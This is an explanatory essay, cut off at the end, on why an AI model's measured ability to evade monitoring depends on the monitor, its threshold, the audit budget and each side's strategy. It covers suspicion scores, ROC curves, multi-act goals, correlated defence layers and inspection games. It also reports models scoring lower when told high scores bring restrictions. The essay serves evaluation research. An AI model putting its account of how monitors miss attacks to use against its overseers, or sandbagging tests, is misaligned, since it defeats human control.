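# Why an AI Model's Ability to Undermine Control Cannot Be Scored Apart from the Monitoring It Faces

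## What control-undermining capability is and how it is tested

A control-undermining capability is an ability that would help an AI system escape or defeat human oversight, whether or not the system has any inclination to use it. Developers and outside evaluators test new AI models for such abilities. One kind of test sets the model against a monitor, which is a person or a second AI system that reads the model's output and rates how suspicious it is. The testers then measure the percentage of attempts in which the model does something forbidden without being caught. A better monitor would have produced a lower percentage for the same model, so the result should not be read as a fact about the model alone, even though it looks like a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can correct for the monitor's effect.

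### Ability and inclination

The International AI Safety Report (2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts, backed by some 30 governments, defines control-undermining capabilities as those that, "if employed, would enable an AI system to undermine human control". Control here means being able to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. The report lists ten candidate capabilities: acting as an agent on long plans, deception, scheming, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness (using information about itself and its surroundings), persuasion, copying itself and adapting, developing AI, offensive cyber skills, and general research. All ten describe behaviour. For example, a system is capable of deception if it can systematically produce false beliefs in others, whether or not it has an inner life.

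The second edition, by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), lists seven capabilities. It drops AI development, cyber skills and general research, which may not mean much because the list is explicitly non-exhaustive. It also replaces "scheming" with "oversight evasion", a smaller change that matters more for measurement. The 2025 wording defined scheming as the ability to identify ways of reaching a goal that involve evading oversight, which an examiner could conceivably test with a written question. Oversight evasion is behaviour that circumvents or disables monitoring mechanisms. A model can only do that if such mechanisms exist, so this capability, unlike theory of mind, is not clearly defined until someone supplies the monitor.

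Both editions keep the ability apart from the inclination, or propensity, to use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the two mathematically. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 option is worth the most on average, but someone too cautious will take the $10 and someone too reckless will try for the $500.

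*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that never does the forbidden thing in a test may be unable to do it, or may not have tried. A low score on a direct test of ability can also mislead. Clare and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions. A capability test therefore has to get the model to make a full effort.

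Even then the phrase "if it tried" leaves something out. Tried against what?

### What the international reports say about oversight

According to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, whether an AI system could feasibly undermine control depends on the tools and resources it can access and on the oversight and other safeguards that people put in place. Better safeguards raise the minimum capability needed to undermine control. AI progress could itself raise that minimum, because some of that progress improves oversight.

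The same survey notes that many of these capabilities still lacked widely accepted benchmarks, and that researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence for some of them. OpenAI had nevertheless run or commissioned evaluations for all ten before releasing its o1 models. The survey does not connect the two observations. If the level of capability needed to undermine control changes whenever the safeguards change, then a benchmark that leaves out the safeguards has no fixed threshold to measure against. In that case, the youth of the field may not be the full explanation for the missing benchmarks, because more years of work on the same design would not supply a threshold.

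By 2026, the dependence on circumstances had become more explicit. Clare and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They describe the environment by how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Their glossary defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". They concede that it is still hard to say how capable a model must be before it is dangerous enough to warrant mandatory measures, partly because capabilities may combine in ways that nobody yet understands well.

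*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats control-undermining behaviour as a difficulty that safety testers already face. It warns that evaluation results may depend substantially on how testers configure the system and set up the evaluation. It therefore says that an evaluation report should give the system version, the environment, the task, the procedure for drawing out the behaviour, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link what the testers saw to a real risk. It also refers to measuring how control-undermining capabilities emerge under particular conditions of model, scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools), environment, task and budget.

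That long list of conditions does not include the monitor by name, though the monitor presumably falls under "environment". This is odd, given that Casper and Mindermann elsewhere call monitors imperfect and open to attack. Two laboratories could follow the advice and still publish evasion results that nobody could compare, because each had described the task in detail but the monitor only briefly.

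### The parts of an evasion test

Designs differ, but an evasion test in its plainest form runs like this:

1. The testers give the model an assigned task, such as writing a piece of software, and a forbidden goal, which is some specific result that the rules of the test prohibit. They also have the model do the assigned task without the forbidden goal, to collect honest outputs for comparison.
2. The monitor reads each output and gives it a suspicion score. It may see only the finished work, or also the steps that led to it.
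3. The defence flags every output whose score is above a threshold. Some honest outputs land above it too, and their share of all honest outputs is the false-positive rate.
4. Flagged outputs go to an audit, a closer review by someone more reliable than the monitor and more expensive. The audit budget caps how many outputs can get one.
5. The verdict combines two findings: whether the forbidden result came about, and whether the defence caught it. Only an attempt that reached the forbidden goal and went uncaught counts as an evasion, and the share of such attempts is the evasion rate.

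The defender's protocol consists of the monitor, the information it receives, its threshold, the audit budget, and the response to an alarm. Changing any of these changes the protocol, even if the monitor's software stays the same.

In the exercise, a blue team designs and operates the defence, and a red team plays the evading model's side. The red team's job is to make a serious attempt at evasion, which supplies the effort that the philosophical definition requires. Without a red team, a low evasion rate could reflect a model's reluctance, and the test would mix propensity into a measurement of capability. Because a half-hearted red team makes any model look harmless, testers also have to record how hard the red team tried.

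The setting imitates a real problem. Casper and Mindermann include among the open lines of research how people can monitor a stronger, untrusted system with the help of weaker systems they have more reason to trust.

### A score with two arguments

In a hypothetical test, a model brings about the forbidden result in 120 of 200 attempts, and the monitor misses 30 of those. The evasion rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. If a weaker monitor misses 90 of the 120, the rate rises to 45% even though the model is the same.

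The natural way to write this is as a function of two arguments, S(model, protocol), which splits into two factors:

S(model, protocol) = P(act) × P(missed, given the act)

P(act) is the chance that the model carries out the forbidden act, and the second factor is the chance that the defence misses the act once it has happened. The factors are 0.60 and 0.25 in the first case above, and 0.60 and 0.75 in the second. They are worth reporting separately because a low rate can have two different causes. The model may be unable to carry out the act, in which case it stays harmless even if the monitor fails. A competent model behind a good monitor may score just as low, but a monitor failure would then be serious.

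Both factors in the formula depend on both the model and the protocol. A defence that halts work at the first alarm will stop some acts before they are complete, which lowers P(act). A model under close scrutiny may also have to settle for a more cautious attempt, which is less likely to succeed. The chance that the monitor misses an act depends on how well the model disguised it. The formula therefore separates two stages of the attempt, but it does not separate the model's share of the result from the protocol's.

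### Why a mathematics question is different

Psychologists who design examinations have a well-tried way of separating the candidate from the question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set out its usual form, which comes from item response theory:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the solver's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. With a = 1 and ability two units above difficulty, the chance is about 88%.

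The formula works because b is a single number that belongs to the question. A problem about prime numbers has the same b for every solver, and b does not change once someone starts solving it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on recent work in which a language model uses a written scale to rate an item's difficulty from its text, so no pool of other test-takers is needed. That would not work for an evasion task, because the text describes only the assigned work and the forbidden goal, and much of the difficulty depends on the monitor.

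Mathematics scores also depend on conditions, such as the time limit or whether calculators are allowed. A tester could likewise fix the monitor, threshold and budget, and treat the package as one item with a difficulty b. This is sensible for one package at one time. But unlike a mathematics exam, the test involves an opponent. A blue team that learns what has been getting through will change the defence, and with it the item's difficulty. The fixed package also needs one value of b that holds for every model, and a monitor that reads one model's output well may read another's badly. Whether that happens often enough to spoil the scheme is a factual question that cannot be settled from the formula.

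### A weak claim and a strong one

Two claims about evasion rates are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that an evasion rate has no meaning without a stated protocol. The strong claim is that nobody can combine results from different protocols into one scale or ranking of models.

The weak claim is well supported. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about tests for harmful output in general. A measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur also shows that a high rate can provide no evidence about whether a model is safe. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against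 safe ones, one result provides 3.17 bits of evidence about which kind is being tested. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, the result provides none. By the same reasoning, testing two models against a monitor that misses nearly everything provides very little evidence about which is better at evading monitoring.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much unstated test conditions can affect a score. It examines an earlier study that compared two methods of getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first method drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising one for judging, while the second drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between the reported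 rates does not establish that the first method is better.

Neither work establishes the strong claim, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not hold it. They argue that comparison is legitimate when the two quantities are worth comparing and are validly measured. Many measurements depend on conditions, often harmlessly. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, for example, and chemists correct for the pressure. Evasion rates could be corrected similarly if a change of protocol affected all models in the same way. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 20% under a lenient protocol. If a strict protocol halves both scores, the ranking and the ratio stay the same. If it instead cuts A to 10% and leaves B at 20%, the ranking reverses, and no single number for each model can reproduce both results.

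So the strong claim needs evidence of the second pattern, and there is some reason to think that pattern possible. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and an automatic judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's mistakes are more often false alarms on the first and missed cases on the second. They also cite a real model whose distinctive style of safe answer was often misclassified as harmful by two judges, which rarely made that error with other models. A monitor in an evasion test is a similar kind of judge, so its errors could also differ between models. Showing that they differ enough to reverse a ranking would take results for several models under several protocols.

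## How the monitor and the audit budget change the score

Moving the threshold of a single monitor can reverse the ranking of two models. The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, the branch of statistics for distinguishing a signal from background noise. In an evasion test, it describes the second factor of the evasion rate, the chance that the defence misses a forbidden act once it has happened. To isolate that factor, the examples below assume that the model always completes the act.

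### Suspicion scores and the threshold

A monitor's suspicion scores form two distributions, one for honest outputs and one for attacks (outputs that contain the forbidden act). A useful monitor gives attacks higher scores on average, but the distributions usually overlap because some honest work looks odd and some attacks look ordinary. For any threshold the defence sets, the false-positive rate is the share of honest outputs that score above it, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that score below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires a monitor that separates the two distributions more.

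The usual measure of how far apart they are is d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the two means divided by their common spread, or standard deviation. Suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, and that one model's attacks have mean 2 and spread 1. Then d′ is 2, and for a threshold t:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the defence has to set the threshold t at 2.33, which is above the average attack's score, so 63% of attacks go unflagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09 and 86% go unflagged. At 10%, it falls to 1.28 and 24% go unflagged. The model, its attacks, the monitor's software and d′ are the same in all three cases, so two laboratories could correctly publish miss rates of 24% and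 86% for this model.

The honest outputs matter as much as the attacks because they determine where the threshold goes. Another model could make identical attacks but do honest work that the monitor rates as slightly stranger, with a mean score of 0.5. The defence would then have to raise the threshold to 2.83 to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, and 80% of the model's attacks would go unflagged instead of 63%, even though they are no better disguised.

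Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured a related effect in detectors for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The detectors check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an outsider has taken control of it. With attacks held at 2% of all cases, varying only the proportion of difficult honest cases changed the share of alerts that were real from 3.9% to 11.7%.

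### The curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks that the monitor flags against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an example from radiology. One reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of which were actually abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". If a hospital acts only on "definitely abnormal" ratings, it finds 33 of the 51 abnormal cases (65%) and raises 2 false alarms among the 58 normal ones (3%). If it also acts on "probably abnormal", it finds 44 (86%) and raises 13 false alarms (22%). Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and the reader's skill is the same at all of them.

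The area under the curve summarizes all this in one number. Hanley and McNeil interpret it as the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The reader in their example scores 0.893. This interpretation holds whatever shape the two distributions have. If both are normally distributed with equal spread, the area is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.92 for the model with a d′ of 2.

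The area under the ROC curve is an obvious candidate for a score that does not depend on the threshold. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, Swets (1988) recommended ROC analysis for medical imaging, materials testing, weather forecasting and information retrieval. He called it the only available measure of accuracy unaffected by the decision-maker's bias or the frequency of the event, and argued that it puts very different systems on a common scale. Evasion testers could likewise report the area for each model, but it would still describe the model and the monitor together, because a different monitor would produce different distributions.

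A summary number leaves out how the monitor performs at particular thresholds, which matters if the audit budget allows only a few of them. Converting the number back to a curve also relies on an assumption that needs checking. In an earlier article, Swets argued that every approach to such data assumes a model, and he set out the models that several common indices imply. For instance, the version of d′ used above assumes that attacks and honest outputs have the same spread.

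### How the audit budget fixes the threshold

Defenders rarely pick a false-positive rate for its own sake. Their audit budget determines how many outputs the monitor can flag. If a share π of all outputs are attacks, then:

share flagged = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × detection rate

When attacks are very rare, the last term almost disappears and the false-positive rate nearly equals the audit budget. If a company has 10,000 outputs a day, one of which is an attack, and enough staff to audit 100, at least 99 of the audited outputs are honest, however good the monitor is. The false-positive rate is therefore about 1%, and the threshold is the score that 1% of honest outputs exceed. For the model with a d′ of 2, that budget leaves a 63% chance of missing the attack. Hiring ten times as many auditors would cut that chance to 24%.

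In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) set each monitor's threshold using only harmless transcripts, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%, and then measure how much misuse the monitor catches. They point out that misuse is rare in deployment, so a limit on false positives there is effectively a limit on everything flagged.

The two limits differ when a test contains many attacks. Suppose half of the test outputs are attacks and the auditors can still review 10% of the total. Even a perfect monitor could send only a fifth of the attacks to audit. With the distributions used above, the threshold has to rise to 2.85, and 80% of attacks go unflagged, compared with 24% for the same 10% budget when attacks are rare. A laboratory that copies another's audit budget but not its proportion of attacks can get a very different evasion rate from the same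 model and monitor.

Computer security faced the problem of rare attacks long before AI oversight did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. One security officer, who has other duties, handles the alarms. Even if the detector catches every trace of an intrusion, its false-alarm rate can be no higher than 1 in 100,000 if two-thirds of the alarms are to be real. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect. If the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, at most 2 of 102 alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond.

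The same arithmetic applies to recent detectors. One that Abbasi and colleagues tested produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one at an attack rate of 2%, with a threshold chosen on the training data, despite an area under the curve of 0.879. If Axelsson was right about tired officers, so many false alerts also make the audit less reliable, so a threshold that looks generous may catch fewer attacks than the curve predicts.

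An audit budget may not match any available threshold, because many monitors give whole-number scores, such as 1 to 10, which allow only a few thresholds. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave the top score to about a quarter of the harmless transcripts in one part of their benchmark. Even the highest threshold therefore had a false-positive rate of about 25% there, and a defence with a 10% budget could use the monitor only by auditing some of the top-scoring transcripts and ignoring others with the same score.

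Estimating the threshold also takes a lot of honest data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than 5%, a tester needs at least 59 independent honest cases. By the same formula, a rate of 1% requires 299 cases and a rate of 0.1% nearly 3,000. Even with enough cases, the threshold may not carry over to new data. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test set. For the model with a d′ of 2, a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 20% would halve the miss rate, from 24% to 12%, without any change to the written protocol.

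### Two models that change places

A stricter threshold can make a model look more dangerous, and it can also change which of two models looks more dangerous. In this example, both models' honest scores still have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Model A's attack scores have a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5, while Model B's have a mean of 2 and a spread of 1.5.

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Model A's attacks unflagged | Model B's attacks unflagged |
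|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 95% | 59% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 61% | 41% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 33% | 32% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 9% | 22% |

Nearly all of model A's attacks score between 0.5 and 2.5, so a high threshold misses almost all of them and a low one catches most. Model B's attacks vary more. Some are blatant enough to exceed even a high threshold, while others are too inconspicuous for a low one to catch. At a threshold of 1.25, where the false-positive rate is 10.6%, each model gets 31% of its attacks past the monitor. Model A gets a larger share past it under a 1% audit budget, and model B does under a 20% budget.

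The area under the curve does not show this. It is higher for model A (0.91) than for model B (0.87) because model A's attacks are easier to detect at every false-positive rate above 10.6%, which covers most of the horizontal axis. They are not easier to detect at the lower rates, where a defender with few auditors has to work. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* explains that the area averages a test's sensitivity over all levels of specificity, including levels of little clinical relevance. In an evasion test, a false-positive rate of 90%, which no defender would tolerate, therefore counts for as much as a rate of 1%.

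Real ROC curves do cross, and Hanley and McNeil noted that two curves can cross even when the areas under them are equal. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods of reading electrocardiograms that both have an area of 0.74. One can do better at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. According to the paper, comparing areas alone is meaningful only if the curves do not cross.

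Gao's results show that the area can be a poor guide to performance at a usable threshold. One monitor had an area of 0.922, almost exactly the same as the model with a d′ of 2. Under that model's normal distributions, a monitor would flag 64% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Gao's monitor, with a threshold set in advance for a 5% budget, flagged none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The comparison is not exact, because Gao calculated the area over single attempts and the alarms over groups of ten, and the 38 cases fell just short of the study's own minimum of 40. Gao also found that one change to a monitor lowered its area but improved its result at a 10% budget.

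Statisticians can partly address this by measuring the area only over the false-positive rates that matter. Any partial area that stops below 10.6% would correctly show that model A is harder to catch under a tight budget. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that the outcome can depend strongly on the range chosen, and that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power. In an evasion test, choosing the range means choosing which audit budgets to consider. The partial area reasonably summarises results for defenders with similar budgets, but the score still depends on the protocol.

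### Audits by random sampling

A defence can also audit outputs at random, without a monitor to pick them. There is then no threshold to argue about, but the budget still moves the score. Suppose that there are n items, that auditors inspect m of them in each round, and that inspecting a defective item exposes the defect with probability d (which has nothing to do with d′). The chance of catching a particular defective item within c rounds is:

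P(caught) = 1 − (1 − dm/n)^c

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this formula to auditors who check a company's data controls. With 20 controls, 8 inspections per round and a detection probability of 0.8, the chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one round. Over three rounds it is 1 − 0.68³, or 69%. The defect therefore escapes detection 68% of the time in a one-round test but 31% of the time in a three-round test, so evasion rates from the two tests are not comparable, even if both used the same auditors.

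Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that better detection or better targeting is worth more than extra auditors. They base this on cost, since automated checks can improve detection at almost no extra expense per inspection. The formula alone does not show it, because d and m enter only as a product. Raising d from 0.8 to 1 or raising m from 8 to 10 lifts the one-round figure to the same 40%.

The 69% figure also depends on each round having a fresh random draw of controls and a fresh chance of recognising the defect. If the auditors inspect the same eight controls every time, they catch the defect about 40% of the time in three rounds, and further rounds add almost nothing. If the 0.8 means that auditors can recognise four-fifths of defects and will never recognise the rest, they catch 63% in three rounds and can never catch more than 80%. A protocol that states only the number of audits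 doesn't specify which of these cases applies.

The score also depends on whether the budget is a fixed number of audits or a share of the outputs. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) considers a voting machine that alters 1% of ballots. Auditors who test the machines at random need more than 450 audits to have a 99% chance of catching an alteration. That number depends on the rate of cheating, so it is the same for small and large elections. For a single attack, however, the total number of outputs matters. The chance that 450 random audits include a single bad output is 4.5% if there are 10,000 outputs and almost zero if there are 10 million. A fixed number of audits can therefore be enough to catch a model that misbehaves regularly but be very unlikely to catch one that needs to misbehave only once.

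Even the method of drawing the sample can affect the chance of catching a bad item. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) compares drawing a fixed number of items with deciding on each item separately by a weighted coin toss. With 100 items, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1%, a fixed draw picks one item and has a 50% chance of hitting a bad one. Separate coin tosses have only a 39.5% chance, because more than a third of the time they select nothing. The two methods have nearly the same chance when bad items are a small fraction of the total.

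Most protocols combine a monitor with an audit, so an attack can get through if the monitor doesn't flag it or if the auditors don't recognise it. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor flags 37% of attacks by the model with a d′ of 2. If auditors recognise 80% of the flagged attacks, the defence catches 30% of all attacks, and the evasion rate rises from 63% to 70%. All these calculations assume that the defence samples at random or follows the monitor's scores. By contrast, *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) surveys models in which an inspector with limited resources chooses where to look.

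### Goals that take many acts

Some forbidden goals take a single act and others take many. If a goal requires k acts, the defence catches each with probability p, and one catch ends the attempt, then the model succeeds with probability:

P(success) = (1 − p)^k

If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each act, a goal that takes one act succeeds 95% of the time, a goal that takes ten succeeds 60% of the time, and a goal that takes twenty succeeds 36% of the time. For the same reason, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes random audits as effective against widespread manipulation and weak against a handful of bad items. If auditors randomly sample one item in ten, their sample includes at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but includes a lone bad item only 10% of the time.

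Because of the exponent, better monitoring also reduces some models' chances of success more than others'. Suppose one model can reach a goal in a single act and another needs twenty. If the monitor catches 1% of acts, the models succeed 99% and 82% of the time. If it catches 20%, they succeed 80% and about 1% of the time. Each monitor is equally good at spotting either model's acts, so the gap widens because of the number of acts, not because one model disguises them better. The first model ranks higher in both cases, but we can learn little about the models from the size of the gap unless the catch rate is reported with it.

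False alarms accumulate in the same way. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per step raises at least one alarm in 64% of honest twenty-step tasks, if the alarms are independent. A protocol therefore has to state whether its false-positive rate refers to steps, tasks or something else. For the model with a d′ of 2, a 5% rate per step leaves 36% of individual attacks unflagged. A 5% rate per twenty-step task requires a rate per step of about 0.26%, which leaves 79% of individual attacks unflagged.

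All these powers assume independence, meaning that whether the defence catches one act has no bearing on whether it catches the next. This assumption is often wrong, because a monitor that fails to recognise an act once is likely to fail again when the same kind of act recurs. Suppose that a monitor catches nothing in half of all tasks and 10% of acts in the other half. Its average catch rate is still 5%, but a goal that takes twenty acts now succeeds 56% of the time instead of 36%. According to Gao, without any assumption about dependence, the chance of at least one alarm can lie anywhere between p and np (or 1, if np is larger), where p is the chance of an alarm on each act and n is the number of acts. For twenty acts with an average catch rate of 5%, the success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

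Layered defences have the same weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which three layers stop 60%, 70% and 50% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attacks get through. If their failures overlap as much as possible, 30% get through, which is no better than the best layer alone. They warn that layers built from the same family of models tend to fail together, as do layers that are all unable to read a particular language. A tester who measures each layer separately and multiplies the miss rates may therefore greatly underestimate the evasion rate. Testing the whole defence against complete attempts avoids this problem, but it takes longer and yields fewer results.

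### Does a better monitor lower every score together?

Someone who wants a single scale for models can accept all this and reply that a better monitor or a larger audit budget lowers every model's score together. If so, a correction like the one chemists make for pressure would still work.

If every model's attacks have the same spread as the honest outputs and differ only in their mean μ, the miss rate is Φ(t − μ). Changing the threshold t then moves all models by the same amount on the underlying scale, so the model with the lowest mean is the hardest to catch at every budget. Models A and B change order because their attacks have unequal spreads. With a spread of s, the miss rate becomes Φ((t − μ)/s), and the same change in t moves model A three times as far as model B on that scale.

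Replacing the monitor is a bigger change than moving its threshold, and the evidence suggests that it does not affect all cases alike. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of finding runs in which an agent reports success on a task it has not completed. When each method could send 10% of the runs to human review, a simple statistical detector found 72% of the false successes and the strongest language model judge found 13%. The language model was not just a weaker version of the detector, because the two caught partly different failures and a weighted combination ranked the runs better than the detector alone. These runs are failures to finish a task rather than attempts to evade a monitor, so they show how monitors can differ but not how evading models would fare.

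Pramod and colleagues found a clearer case of uneven effects. They compared two versions of a monitor that reads the whole transcript, one judging the intent behind the tasks taken together and the other judging the agent's latest action. On attacks that split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, both versions had an area under the curve of at least 0.90, even on a small model. On attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, the intent version scored only 0.58 to 0.71, while the action version scored 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the size of the model behind it. If two evading models favoured different kinds of attack, switching from the intent to the action version could lower the score of the model that favoured hidden instructions and leave the other's almost unchanged.

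Monitors themselves may not have a fixed order from worse to better. Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of an agent's tool calls that involved tools the detectors had met in training, and the detectors' ranking reversed when that share fell below about 50%. Withholding information about the tools during some of the training removed most of the reversal. Poor performance on a new benchmark was harder to fix. One type of detector reached an area under the curve of 0.996 when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but none of the detectors trained on a different benchmark did better than chance there.

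None of these studies ranks several evading models under several monitors, so they do not show how often real models change rank, but they do make it unsafe to assume that the ranking will hold. For a given monitor, testers can check this by plotting both models' curves on the same axes, using honest and attacking outputs from each. If one curve lies above the other at every false-positive rate the defence might use, the ranking is the same at all of those audit budgets. A new monitor requires new curves, and whether results from many monitors can be combined into one number per model is a separate statistical question.

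## How each side's strategy changes the score

The miss rates so far are for a model that makes the same kind of attack whatever the defence does. A capable model, or a red team acting for it, would look for the attack that works best against the current defence, and the blue team would change the defence in response. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way of handling this. It also gives a serious argument against the strong claim, because the evasion rate when both sides play as well as they can does not depend on the plan one blue team used.

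### Two methods against two audit plans

Suppose that a model has two methods of reaching a forbidden goal, X and Y, and that the blue team has enough auditors to run either of two audit plans, P or Q. The evasion rates form a payoff matrix, a table with one side's choices as rows and the other's as columns:

| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Method Y | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model's side aims for a high score and the blue team aims for a low one. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

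A tester who runs plan P every day against a model that always uses X will report an evasion rate of 10%. If the model knows the plan, it will switch to Y, and the tester will report 80%. Y is the model's best response to P, meaning the choice that does best against what the other side is doing. The blue team's best response to Y is Q, which lowers the rate to 20%, but the model can then raise it to 70% by switching back to X. Neither side can settle on one choice without giving the other a reason to change.

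Both sides can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the blue team uses plan P with probability p, then:

evasion rate of X = 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.6p

evasion rate of Y = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The model will use whichever method has the higher success rate, so the blue team should make the two rates equal. Both are 0.45 at p = 5/12, and any other p raises one of them. For example, if the blue team splits evenly between the plans, Y succeeds half the time.

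The model can guarantee the same 0.45 evasion rate by tossing a coin to choose between X and Y. Its rate is then the average of 0.1 and 0.8 against plan P and the average of 0.7 and 0.2 against plan Q, which is 0.45 in both cases. The blue team therefore cannot push the rate below 0.45.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in a zero-sum game between two players with finitely many choices. This is the minimax theorem:

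max over x of (min over y of S(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of S(x, y))

Here x is the evader's mixed strategy, y is the defender's, and S is the evasion rate. Both sides of the equation equal the value of the game.

The blue team could publish the 5/12 probability of plan P without raising the evasion rate, but it has to keep each day's draw secret. A model that learned the day's plan every morning would use Y on P days and X on Q days, and would succeed 5/12 × 0.8 + 7/12 × 0.7, or 74%, of the time. If a test report describes the audit plans but omits what the red team knew about them, readers can't tell whether the evasion rate was 45%, with the draw secret, or 74%, with the draw known.

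### Inspection games

The theory of such contests grew out of arms control. In the 1960s, the mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed a game in which an inspector spreads m inspections over n periods and an inspectee wants to break a treaty in one of them. The inspectee can count the inspections as they happen. An inspection always exposes a violation in the same period, but the inspector learns nothing about uninspected periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a generalization of Dresher's game.

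The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose that the inspector loses one point for an uncaught violation and gains one for a caught violation. If the inspector uses the inspection in the first period and finds nothing, the inspectee can safely violate in the second. If both wait, the inspector can still cover the second period, and the inspectee gives up. The inspector's payoffs for the first period are:

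| | Inspectee waits | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | +1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The same method shows that the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one-third, and that the value of the game is a loss of one-third of a point. An analyst can solve longer games by working backwards from the last period, because each entry in the table is either a final result or the value of a shorter game.

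The value in points differs from the evasion rate because it also counts the reward for a catch. At this equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), the inspectee gets away with a violation 44% of the time. If a caught violation ended the attempt with no further loss to either side, the figure would be 50%. The inspectee is equally skilled in both versions but more cautious in the first. A red team that loses points for every detection may likewise record a lower evasion rate than one that only has to start again, so the scoring rules for the exercise belong in the protocol too.

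Without a penalty for capture, the optimal inspection schedule is equally likely to pick any set of m of the n periods. A single violation then escapes detection with probability 1 − m/n, which is 80% for two inspections in ten periods.

Von Stengel also allows several violations, each with its own reward. One application is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. If only the completed series of k violations is worth anything, and capture carries no extra penalty, the general solution reduces to:

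V = C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

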